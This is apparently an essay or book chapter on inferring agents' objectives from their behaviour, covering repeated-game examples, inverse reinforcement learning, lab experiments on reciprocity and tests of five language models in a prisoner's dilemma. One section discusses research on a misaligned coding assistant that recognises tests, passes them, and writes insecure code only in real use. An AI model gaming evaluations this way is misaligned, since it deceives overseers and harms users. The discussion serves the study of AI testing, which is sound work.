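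Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder has refused every offer below 4. A new proposer now meets it in a game that both know will last one round, so a reputation is worth nothing. If the responder was building a reputation, it will accept an offer of 1, leaving the proposer with 9. If it dislikes unfairness, it will still refuse anything below 4, leaving the proposer with nothing. Offering 4 guarantees the proposer 6, so offering 1 is better only if the probability of the reputation explanation is above two thirds. A proposer who starts with a probability of 0.8 therefore offers 1.

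The responder may also be hiding its motives, as an ordinary firm does in the chain store game. The article suggests choosing prior probabilities carefully and averaging over many models that fit equally well. In the example, the proposer already weighs both explanations, so only a better prior or a different kind of evidence would help.

A model can forecast well without containing the true objective. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) look for payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the observed play on average. They call the result a simulacrum, because several equilibria can generate the same play and the one they find need not be the real one. Their method predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. But if the rules of such a market changed, different sets of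 payoffs that fitted the old prices equally well could predict different new prices.

### Four changes to the supplier's game

The table below compares four suppliers with δ = 0.9, all of whom stay honest with a grim-trigger buyer. One is selfish, two are altruistic with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 on the buyer's payoff, and one is principled with a bonus of 2.5 for honesty. The first three rows give their payoffs, and the others show how they respond if one thing about the game changes.

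| | Selfish | Altruistic, w = 0.2 | Altruistic, w = 0.7 | Principled, b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from an honest, paid-for deal | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Payoff from cheating a buyer who pays | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best payoff per round once the buyer stops paying | 1 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Known last round** | Cheats | Cheats | Honest | Honest |
| **Delivery that the buyer can never check** | Cheats | Cheats | Honest | Honest |
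| **Buyer who always pays** | Cheats every time | Cheats every time | Honest | Honest |
| **Single larger temptation** | Cheats above 21 | Cheats above 25.2 | Cheats above 19.5 | Cheats above 32.5 |

In a known last round, the supplier compares only the payoffs of that round. If the buyer still pays, the supplier with w = 0.7 gets 5.1 from honesty and 5 from cheating, so it stays honest. If the buyer also knows that the trade is ending and withholds payment, the same suppliers stay honest, because the two on the right would rather send sound goods without payment than send poor ones. Advance notice of the end changes little if the buyer plays grim trigger throughout, because the selfish supplier still does better by waiting until the last round to cheat, which keeps its record clean until then.

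The result is the same when the buyer can't observe the supplier's action, because cheating then has no effect on later rounds. But the chance of detection has to be very low. The selfish supplier gains 2 by cheating once and loses 2 in every later round if the buyer finds out, so at δ = 0.9 a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to keep it honest. The buyer learns nothing from a delivery it never checks, so someone else has to inspect the goods without the supplier knowing.

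A buyer who never punishes also removes the consequences of cheating, but loses heavily because it gets nothing from each poor shipment. The supplier must also believe that the buyer will keep paying. A supplier that has dealt only with buyers who punished promptly may stay honest out of caution, which an observer could mistake for principle.

These three changes distinguish suppliers with w above 2/3 or b above 2 from all others, but not altruistic suppliers from selfish ones, because the supplier with w = 0.2 cares about the buyer and still cheats in every case.

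The result changes if the supplier can, once and without warning, get a larger payoff X by cheating instead of the usual 5. The selfish supplier cheats if 0.1X + 0.9 × 1 exceeds 3, so X must be above 21. The supplier with w = 0.7 cheats if 0.1X + 0.9 × 3.5 exceeds 5.1, so X need only be above 19.5. Losing the buyer's payments lowers its payoff by only 1.6 a round, compared with 2 for the selfish supplier, because it still sends sound goods and values what the buyer gains from them.

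More concern for the buyer therefore does not always make a supplier more resistant to temptation. The critical value of X rises from 21 at w = 0 to 26.25 at w = 1/4, then falls to 21 at w = 0.6 and 15 at w = 1. Suppose a buyer chooses the supplier with w = 0.7 because it was honest in a last round, then places an order on which cheating would be worth 20. Of the four suppliers, only this one would cheat on that order.

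The temptation test also depends on patience. A selfish supplier with a δ of about 0.892 would give in at 19.5, just like the altruistic one with a δ of 0.9. The last round distinguishes the two suppliers because patience makes no difference there. An observer therefore learns more from combining changes than from repeating any one of them.

### Choosing environments to recover rewards

Computer scientists study a single-agent version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent's actions affect which state it moves to next. The observer knows how the environment works and tries to infer the agent's reward in each state.

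Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an agent's rewards are hard to infer from its behaviour. Representational unidentifiability arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and because constant rewards are consistent with any behaviour. No experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when rewards that differ in more than scale or an added constant lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment. An observer can reduce it by changing the environment.

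Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the journey. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarded and roughly how its reward compares with x's.

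If the experimenter can build any environment, a short procedure finds every reward to a chosen accuracy:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choice shows which it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar contest finds the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a lottery between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. These odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

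The experimenter can run the comparisons for many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. The lottery works the same way as the supplier's switching points.

Real experimenters have fewer options. The buyer, for example, can change how it pays but can't easily change the supplier's costs. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh choose each new one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this method needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single environment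 was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

An observer who can't run experiments may still find agents who share an objective but face different conditions. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact test for whether the behaviour of two such agents reveals their common reward. They assume that agents get a known bonus for varying their actions, so every action has some chance of occurring, and its frequency shows how strongly the agent prefers it.

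A state's value is the total of discounted rewards and bonuses from that state onwards. With one agent, the observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour. With two agents, the reward functions calculated from their behaviour must agree, which gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. If there are |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of these equations are independent.

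We can apply this test to two suppliers who have the same payoffs but different known discount factors, and who each face a grim-trigger buyer. There are two states (the buyer still pays or has stopped) and two actions, which gives four equations. Two of them have the same left-hand side because neither action can bring back a buyer who has stopped paying. That leaves three independent equations, exactly the number needed for the observer to recover the payoffs in principle. But the observer would also need to know how often each supplier cheats a paying buyer and how often each sends sound goods to one who has stopped paying, and a hundred honest deals contain no examples of either.

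Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify some rewards, however many agents it sees, whenever some part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a supplier might like economic booms, but its conduct can't reveal this if nothing it does affects them. The preference could still matter in a new game where the supplier had some influence over the economy.

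An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new game without knowing the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two agents would produce optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise uses several tasks and aims mainly to generalize to new ones. The buyer would need to learn enough to predict how the supplier will handle the final delivery, even if the supplier's other payoffs remained unknown.

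### Learning a game by paying the players

An outsider can also change a game by adding payments. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a principal knows which actions are available but not how the agents value them. In each round, it promises each agent a payment for every possible action, watches what the agents do, and adjusts the payments.

The agents must be no-regret learners, but they need not be in equilibrium. A no-regret learner's average payoff may fall short of what its best single action would have earned, but the shortfall shrinks towards zero over time. Such agents can respond slowly, so the principal can't simply raise a payment until the agent switches. If an agent has done much better than any single action would have, the principal may learn nothing from its choices for a long time afterwards.

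The method works by making the agent indifferent between its actions. For one agent with m actions, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with equal payments for all actions.
2. After each round, lower the payments for the actions the agent used, in proportion to how much it used them, then adjust all the payments so that their total stays fixed.
3. At the end, average the payments for each action over all rounds and reverse their signs to estimate the agent's utilities.

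Suppose the buyer always pays and the supplier gets 3 from sound goods and 5 from poor ones. If the payments for each action start at 5, their averages approach 6 for sound goods and 4 for poor ones. The supplier then gets a total of 9 from either action, and the difference of 2 between the average payments equals its gain from cheating. For the supplier with w = 0.7, the averages would approach 4.95 and 5.05, which shows that it slightly prefers honesty.

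Zhang and colleagues prove that the error falls below ε after a number of rounds proportional to at most

(m³ + C²m²)/ε²,

where C measures how quickly the agent's regret shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes up to four times as many rounds. No method can avoid the dependence on 1/ε² for this class of learners.

With several agents, the algorithm studies one at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. It uses private signals to tell them what to do and to keep each agent's earlier experience from distorting later measurements. The number of rounds is still proportional to 1/ε², multiplied by a polynomial in C and the number of possible action combinations. The result doesn't determine any part of an agent's payoff that depends only on the other agents' actions, so the principal couldn't detect the extra 10 that the insured supplier gets when the buyer withholds payment.

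The no-regret assumption excludes the patient supplier in the running example. When it is honest with a grim-trigger buyer, it passes up a gain of 2 in every round, so its average regret by this measure stays at 2. If the supplier knew that the buyer was being paid to continue whatever happened, it would no longer fear punishment. But a far-sighted supplier might then misrepresent its preferences to get higher payments later, and the guarantee doesn't cover agents who do this.

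### Predicting decisions when the objective is known

Knowing an agent's objective may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that maximizes expected utility. An observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it receives in one setting, where the agent correctly predicts the effects of each decision. The observer doesn't see the agent's causal model, which determines what it expects under new conditions.

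In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is naturally at a certain level, A always works and B works half the time. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to this level.

The data do not show how the other 60 per cent would respond to treatment at the new level. The system might believe that all of them would recover with B and none with A. It would then expect a success rate of 0.4 for A and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for B, and choose B. With the opposite belief, it would expect 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, and choose A. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

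In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out B exactly when

P(A works, level occurs) > P(B works, level occurs) + P(level does not occur).

The left side is the lowest success rate the system could expect from A, and the right side is the highest it could expect from B. With the same success rates, the condition holds if more than two thirds of patients naturally have this level of blood pressure. The general theorem's condition is necessary and sufficient, so no other method could exclude more decisions using the same data.

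Observing the agent in several settings can tighten the bounds. But if the agent knows that something has changed and the observer can't tell how the agent interprets the change, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out. Similarly, even a buyer who knew the supplier's payoffs and patience couldn't predict how the supplier would respond to a new inspector without knowing whether it thought its chance of being caught was above or below one in nine.

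These bounds assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility. They widen if the agent has adopted an objective that is related but not identical to the measured one. Suppose a patient who recovers by the observer's measure has at least a 90 per cent chance of also recovering by the system's own measure. The system could then prefer B by as much as 0.64, up from 0.4, and A by as much as 0.82, up from 0.8. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, Bellot and colleagues conclude that observed behaviour does not limit what the agent might choose in the new setting.

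### Tests that an agent may recognize

A selfish supplier will ship sound goods if it recognizes that an apparently unchecked delivery is a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in tests of AI systems. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and uses it 10,000 times if it never writes insecure code in those tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code when in use.

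If a misaligned assistant would misbehave at random in 1 per cent of tasks, a clean result on the tests would lower the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognize tests and its objective concerns only what happens in use, it will pass them all, and the odds will stay even.

If a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real use, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. If it values complying no more than being rejected, its best rate of misbehaviour is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code in about ten of the 10,000 real tasks. The tests therefore catch many misaligned assistants and limit the harm done by those that pass.

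In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out which of these effects an evaluator should aim for. Suppose the evaluator gains 2 from a good action in use and loses 1 from a bad one, while a misaligned agent loses 1 from a good action and gains 3 from a bad one. The evaluator benefits from using this agent if the agent acts well more than a third of the time, and the agent benefits from being used if it acts well less than three quarters of the time. Tests can therefore discipline the agent by making it act well often enough to be worth using.

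In this model, disciplining an agent is worthwhile only if the product of the evaluator's and the agent's gains exceeds 1. If the gains were 0.5 for the evaluator and 1 for the agent, the evaluator would need the agent to behave well more than two thirds of the time, but the agent would be willing to do so no more than half the time. The evaluator could then only screen, which means using tests to identify and reject misaligned agents. A disciplined agent behaves well because it wants to be used, much as the selfish supplier does because it wants to keep trading.

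If the agent can't distinguish tests from real use, an evaluator that runs enough tests and commits to a rule for accepting agents can get arbitrarily close to its best result in either case. Without that commitment, the evaluator can still screen agents but can't discipline them as fully. Chen and colleagues find that screening also works when the agent gets noisy clues about whether it is being tested.

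Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that sometimes sees proof that it is in real use. If this happens often enough, the assistant's best strategy can be to misbehave only when it sees such proof and comply otherwise. It then passes every test, so running more tests does not increase the chance of catching it.

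## Experiments that separate motives for cooperation

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, and can tell players which round is the last. Economists have used this control to study why people cooperate in repeated games. Many of them, including Sobel (2005) in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, distinguish between two kinds of reciprocity. People who reciprocate instrumentally return a kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or gain a useful reputation. People who reciprocate intrinsically do so because the kindness has made them care more about the person who showed it.

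### Choosing in advance for the last round

Cooperation may drop in the last round because people had been cooperating strategically, or because people who are happy to cooperate with a cooperator expect their partner to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these explanations by asking players to choose in advance what they would do if the round was the last and what they would do if it was not.

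In one experiment, 180 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with one player moving first. In the main treatment, which had 30 pairs, the first mover chose one action in case the game continued and another in case the round was the last. The second mover made four choices, responding to cooperation and to defection in each of those cases. The computer then revealed whether the game would continue and applied the matching choices. A second mover who returns cooperation in the last round can't be doing it for the sake of later rounds. Refusing to return it can't reflect a pessimistic guess about the first mover either, since that choice applies only if the first mover has cooperated.

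The payoffs were T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10, and the game had a 60 per cent chance of continuing after each round. A selfish player would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner only if this chance were at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or 61 per cent, so two players who knew each other to be selfish couldn't sustain cooperation. But a selfish second mover could still gain by building a reputation if a few first movers were willing to cooperate to the end (2.8 per cent would be enough under Reuben and Suetens's simplifying assumptions).

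| Second mover's strategy | Share of all strategies | Share of second movers' cooperative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 44% | 0% |
| Returns cooperation except in the last round (reputation building) | 33% | 57% |
| Returns cooperation in every round (strong reciprocity) | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperates | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | 12% |

We can use the full list of strategies to answer a version of the buyer's question. About 48 per cent of second movers' strategies would produce a clean record if the first mover always cooperated and the game went on. Only 29 per cent of those strategies also return cooperation in the last round, so about seven in ten second movers with a clean record would defect at the end. This estimate rests on only 30 people.

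Reputation builders defect at the end, but many of them could still care a good deal about their partners. A second mover who cooperates in the last round gives up 11 points and raises the partner's payoff by 12. Altruists who value each of the partner's points at w, relative to their own, would do this only if w were at least 11/12, or about 0.92.

Reuben and Suetens also examined why cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds. First movers who expected their partners to defect accounted for 18.6 points of the drop, and second movers who had been cooperating strategically accounted for 13.6. Because expectations explain more than half of the drop, first movers' last-round choices are poor evidence of what they wanted.

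### Accepting losses so that a partner can gain

*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, a working paper by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), used a different game to separate the motives. In each period, the computer drew a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, with a total between 0 and 100. The players received these amounts if both accepted, and nothing otherwise. A player could therefore accept a loss to give their partner a larger gain.

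Each motive predicts a different pattern of acceptance:

- A selfish player who looks ahead accepts losses up to a fixed limit, whatever the partner stands to gain, because it expects the partner to do the same later. In the equilibrium that Cabral and colleagues consider most natural, the limit is 27.
- An altruistic player also looks at the partner's gain. With w = 0.5, it would accept a loss of 30 if the partner gained 90, but not if the partner gained 35.
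- An intrinsic reciprocator accepts more if the partner has willingly accepted losses in the past.

The participants, 132 undergraduates at New York University, each played ten such games. Every game lasted at least six periods, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each additional period. To keep the importance of future payoffs relative to current ones constant throughout the game, the researchers multiplied payoffs by a factor that fell from 3.05 in the first period to 1 in the sixth.

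A fixed limit for each person fitted about 94 per cent of decisions. In statistical tests on each person's choices, 98 people responded only to their own payoff and 26 also responded to their partner's. The partner's past kindness had a significant effect on only five people. These tests could miss a weak concern for the partner, so some of the 98 may not have been entirely selfish.

Cabral and colleagues also told some participants when they had reached the last period of a game. Among those who changed partners after every game, people accepted 11 per cent of loss-making offers in a known last period and 19 per cent in earlier ones. Among those who kept the same partner for all ten games, the rates were 24 and 23 per cent. The last period of one game did not end their relationship, so they still had a reason to protect their reputation. A last round is a good test of motives only if the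 players don't expect to meet again.

The published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), also concludes that people mostly accepted losses for selfish, forward-looking reasons, but adds that past kindness affects behaviour in a subtler way. In the working paper, participants whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. A selfish player might do this too, after learning that its partner reliably returned favours.

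### Generosity in one game and cooperation in another

Another approach is to measure altruism separately. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people, mainly Boston-area undergraduates, play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then a dictator game, in which each person divided $6 between themselves and a stranger. The stranger could not respond, so giving money couldn't bring any later benefit in the experiment. About 45 per cent of participants gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

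In the repeated game, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. The game continued with probability 7/8 after each round. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, which was meant to imitate real misunderstandings.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 units, the only equilibrium was to defect in every round. In this treatment, people who gave money in the dictator game cooperated more often than those who gave nothing. In the other three treatments, which had equilibria with some cooperation, the estimated effect of giving was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. People who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely than those who gave to use the strategy of always defecting in these three treatments.

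This fits the altruistic supplier's region of w and δ, where concern for the partner matters only if future trade is not valuable enough to sustain cooperation by itself.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the effect of giving differs significantly between the two kinds of treatment only after Dreber and colleagues control for individual characteristics such as age, gender and field of study. Second, the dictator game measures generosity to a stranger, which may differ from loyalty to a partner who has been cooperating.

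Two further results support the selfish explanation. When asked why they cooperated, a large majority of participants rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, doing the right thing or avoiding upset. Dreber and colleagues also tested a standard model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. With the usual parameter values, such people would do best by always defecting in the harshest treatment and, in the others, by defecting first and then copying their partner, which participants rarely did. The model therefore explained cooperation no better than the pursuit of money.

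### How cooperation varies with the chance of another round

If people cooperate for the sake of later rounds, they should do so more when later rounds are more likely. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied this in laboratory experiments. According to Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, Dal Bó and Fréchette argued in 2011 that the continuation probability has no apparent effect in the first repeated game people play but a substantial one in later games. As participants gain experience, average cooperation falls in games where no equilibrium supports it and rises where conditions strongly favour it.

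Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder added newer results to the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected from earlier experiments, for a total of 161 sessions with 2,612 participants.

| Continuation probability | In the supplier's game | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low for any equilibrium with cooperation | Below 0.5 | 20 | 10.5% |
| High enough for such an equilibrium, but too low for grim trigger to beat constant defection when the partner is equally likely to play either | 0.5 to 0.6 | 28 | 18.6% |
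| Higher | Above 0.6 | 113 | 53.6% |

Cooperation rates in the last two rows were far lower than many economic models would predict. These models assume that players reach the most cooperative equilibrium available, which would mean nearly everyone cooperating in those rows. In the middle row, the rates were closer to those in games where no equilibrium supports cooperation.

An observer who assumes that players cooperate whenever they can do so in equilibrium will misread people's objectives. Suppose two selfish players have the supplier's payoffs and δ = 0.55. They could cooperate in equilibrium but, like most people in the middle row, they defect because neither trusts the other to start by cooperating. An observer who knows δ, R and P must conclude that cheating is too tempting, and solving 0.55 < (T − 3)/(T − 1) gives T > 5.44, although T is 5.

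Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predict cooperation better with a simple model of learning. In it, the probability that a player cooperates in the first round of a new game is

1/(1 + exp(−(k₀ + k₁Δ + e))).

Here Δ is the continuation probability minus the higher of the two thresholds in the table, k₀ and k₁ are constants fitted to the data, and e represents the player's experience. After each game, e changes in proportion to the player's total payoff, rising if the player began by cooperating and falling if the player began by defecting. In later rounds, players mostly keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and keep defecting after mutual defection. If one cooperated and the other defected, each cooperates in the next round with a probability of roughly one third.

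The model has six parameters, none of which represents concern for the partner. It predicts average cooperation in new sessions at least as well as the machine-learning methods that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried.

In this model, people who follow the same rule can behave very differently, because whether they learn to cooperate or defect depends on how their first few partners play. This can explain why some participants consistently defect even in games that strongly favour cooperation. For intermediate values of Δ, cooperation rates still varied widely between simulated sessions after 10,000 games, with 90 per cent of them falling between 0 and 79 per cent. Differences in behaviour can therefore come from which partners people happen to meet, and an observer who attributes them all to differences in objectives will overestimate how much objectives vary.

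### Mistakes that look like strategy

Classifying people's motives assumes that they understand the game. Someone who returns cooperation and then defects in the last round looks calculating, but may be following a habit that works well outside the laboratory.

Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, tested this with 142 students, who played a game with one certain round and a 50 per cent chance of a second. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator and 9 for cooperating against a defector. Mutual defection earned each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation earned each 37 in one treatment and 30 in the other. If the first mover cooperated in the first round, the second mover could gain 13 or 20 points by defecting. Defecting could reduce their expected earnings from the possible second round by at most 12.5 points, half the difference between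 50 and 25. Someone who wanted only money should therefore have defected in the first round, whatever they believed about their partner.

Many participants did not. After at least ten practice games, second movers still used the strategy of reciprocating and then defecting 19 per cent of the time when R was 37, and 6 per cent when R was 30. They used the strategy of always reciprocating 14 per cent of the time in both treatments.

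Random error explains at most part of this. People made the mistake more often when it cost them less, as we would expect of errors, but they rarely made a different mistake that cost less. Second movers defected in the first round and reciprocated in the second only 3 per cent of the time, even though this had a higher expected payoff than reciprocating and then defecting. Reuben and Suetens suggest that people may be applying a general rule about building a reputation or may have weak social preferences.

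The altruism weight w illustrates the second suggestion. Suppose R is 37 and a second mover is sure that the first mover will cooperate and then copy the second mover's action. The second mover's best strategy is to always defect if w is below 0.025, to always reciprocate if w is above 0.46, and to reciprocate and then defect if w is in between. A person who values a partner's dollar at 40 cents would therefore look just like an instrumental reciprocator. The same problem affects the 2012 experiment, so its 57 per cent is better read as the share of cooperation that depended on the prospect of future interaction than as the share that came from selfish people.

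Lack of experience could bias the results the other way. In the 2012 experiment, each person played the repeated game only once, and other experiments show that people learn to cooperate strategically when an equilibrium supports it. Reuben and Suetens therefore regard their estimate of strategic cooperation as a possible lower bound.

Participants also form beliefs about each other's motives. In *You always meet twice*, participants played a two-round trust game. Some knew from the start that they would meet again, and others didn't know until the second round was announced. The players in this second group couldn't have reciprocated in the first round to gain from the next one. Participants expected instrumental reciprocity from their partners and rewarded intrinsic reciprocity.

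### Do people play the strategies they report?

People may act differently in the moment from how they say they would. Reuben and Suetens (2012) used two control treatments to check this. In one, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last. In the other, second movers also saw the first mover's action before responding, as in ordinary play.

Both players cooperated in 16 to 19 per cent of rounds in all three treatments, and none of the differences in cooperation rates was statistically significant. The check is less reassuring for the most important choice, which is how second movers respond when the first mover cooperates in the last round. They cooperated in return 21 per cent of the time in the main treatment and 13 per cent in ordinary play, but the second figure comes from only eight pairs, too few to detect even a large difference.

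In a 2019 paper, Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked participants directly for their strategies. Reuben and Suetens cite an earlier version as evidence that tit-for-tat is one of the most common cooperative strategies. Studies that estimate strategies from actions also find that tit-for-tat is common, along with grim trigger and constant defection. But the way the question is asked can affect which strategies people report. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that when Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha let people specify probabilities instead of fixed actions, most preferred to randomize, though less so over time.

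We can know a player's strategy without knowing the motive behind it. Reuben and Suetens learned more about motives because they asked about a round in which cooperating could not increase future profit.

### Five language models in the same game

Researchers have run similar experiments on large language models. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

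The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the supplier's game. The researchers called the two actions L and R in the prompt and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. They described the previous round and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They asked each model for its first move 50 times, and for its next move 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. In the first round, Gemini cooperated 41 times out of 50 and the others cooperated every time. The models differed mainly in how they responded to defection.

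| Model | After the other player alone defected | After the model alone defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Defects | Cooperates 1 time in 50 | Cooperates 21 times in 50 |
| GPT-4o | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| GPT-5 | Defects | Cooperates 27 times in 50 | Cooperates |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperates 13 times in 50 | Cooperates 49 times in 50 | Cooperates 28 times in 50 |

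The models also played each other in games that they knew would last at least ten rounds. They all cooperated in every round, so the differences in the table never appeared, and the games couldn't confirm that the models would respond to a real defection as they did to a described one.

In one of several variations on the game, Pal and colleagues told the models that it would end after each round with a probability of 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. A player who cooperates for the sake of future payoffs should cooperate less as this probability rises. Gemini did cooperate less in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less cooperative only after rounds in which it had defected. Claude and Llama gave the same responses at all four probabilities, and GPT-4o's responses changed in no consistent direction.

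In another set of prompts, the payoff for mutual cooperation was always 10, and the gain from defecting rose from 0 to 10. The models generally cooperated less as the gain grew, though not always steadily. GPT-5 defected almost constantly at the highest gains, while Claude kept the same strategy until the gain reached 10, when the payoff for mutual cooperation was no higher than for mutual defection.

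When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier one. The other four still cooperated in all ten rounds. No model defected from the start, although the unravelling argument implies that all of them should have.

Cooperation in a known last round is harder to interpret in a language model than in a person playing for money. The researchers who paid human participants knew that most of them wanted money, but nobody knows whether a model values points. The four models may have had something like a preference for cooperation, but they may also have failed to take into account that the round was the last, or reproduced a pattern from their training text. GPT-5 acted like a selfish player who expects its partner to reciprocate, but a model that had learned how people usually play such games could act the same way.

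When a single sentence, "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", was added to the prompt, all five models switched to defecting almost always. When the added sentence was "Be a saint", four of them cooperated in every situation, and Llama did so except after rounds in which only the other player had defected. An observer who saw only the responses without these additions could easily have mistaken default behaviour for a settled objective.

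Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt was more revealing. The original prompt already described the model's final reward as its total points, so the new sentence did not change the game. A player that was already maximizing points had no reason to act differently. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection, which earns fewer points than cooperation in a long game against a partner who retaliates. Either these models had not been maximizing points before, or the sentence changed how they approached the problem.

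Claude's choices also depended on how much history the prompt included. When Pal and colleagues described only the last round, Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When they described the last two rounds, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.
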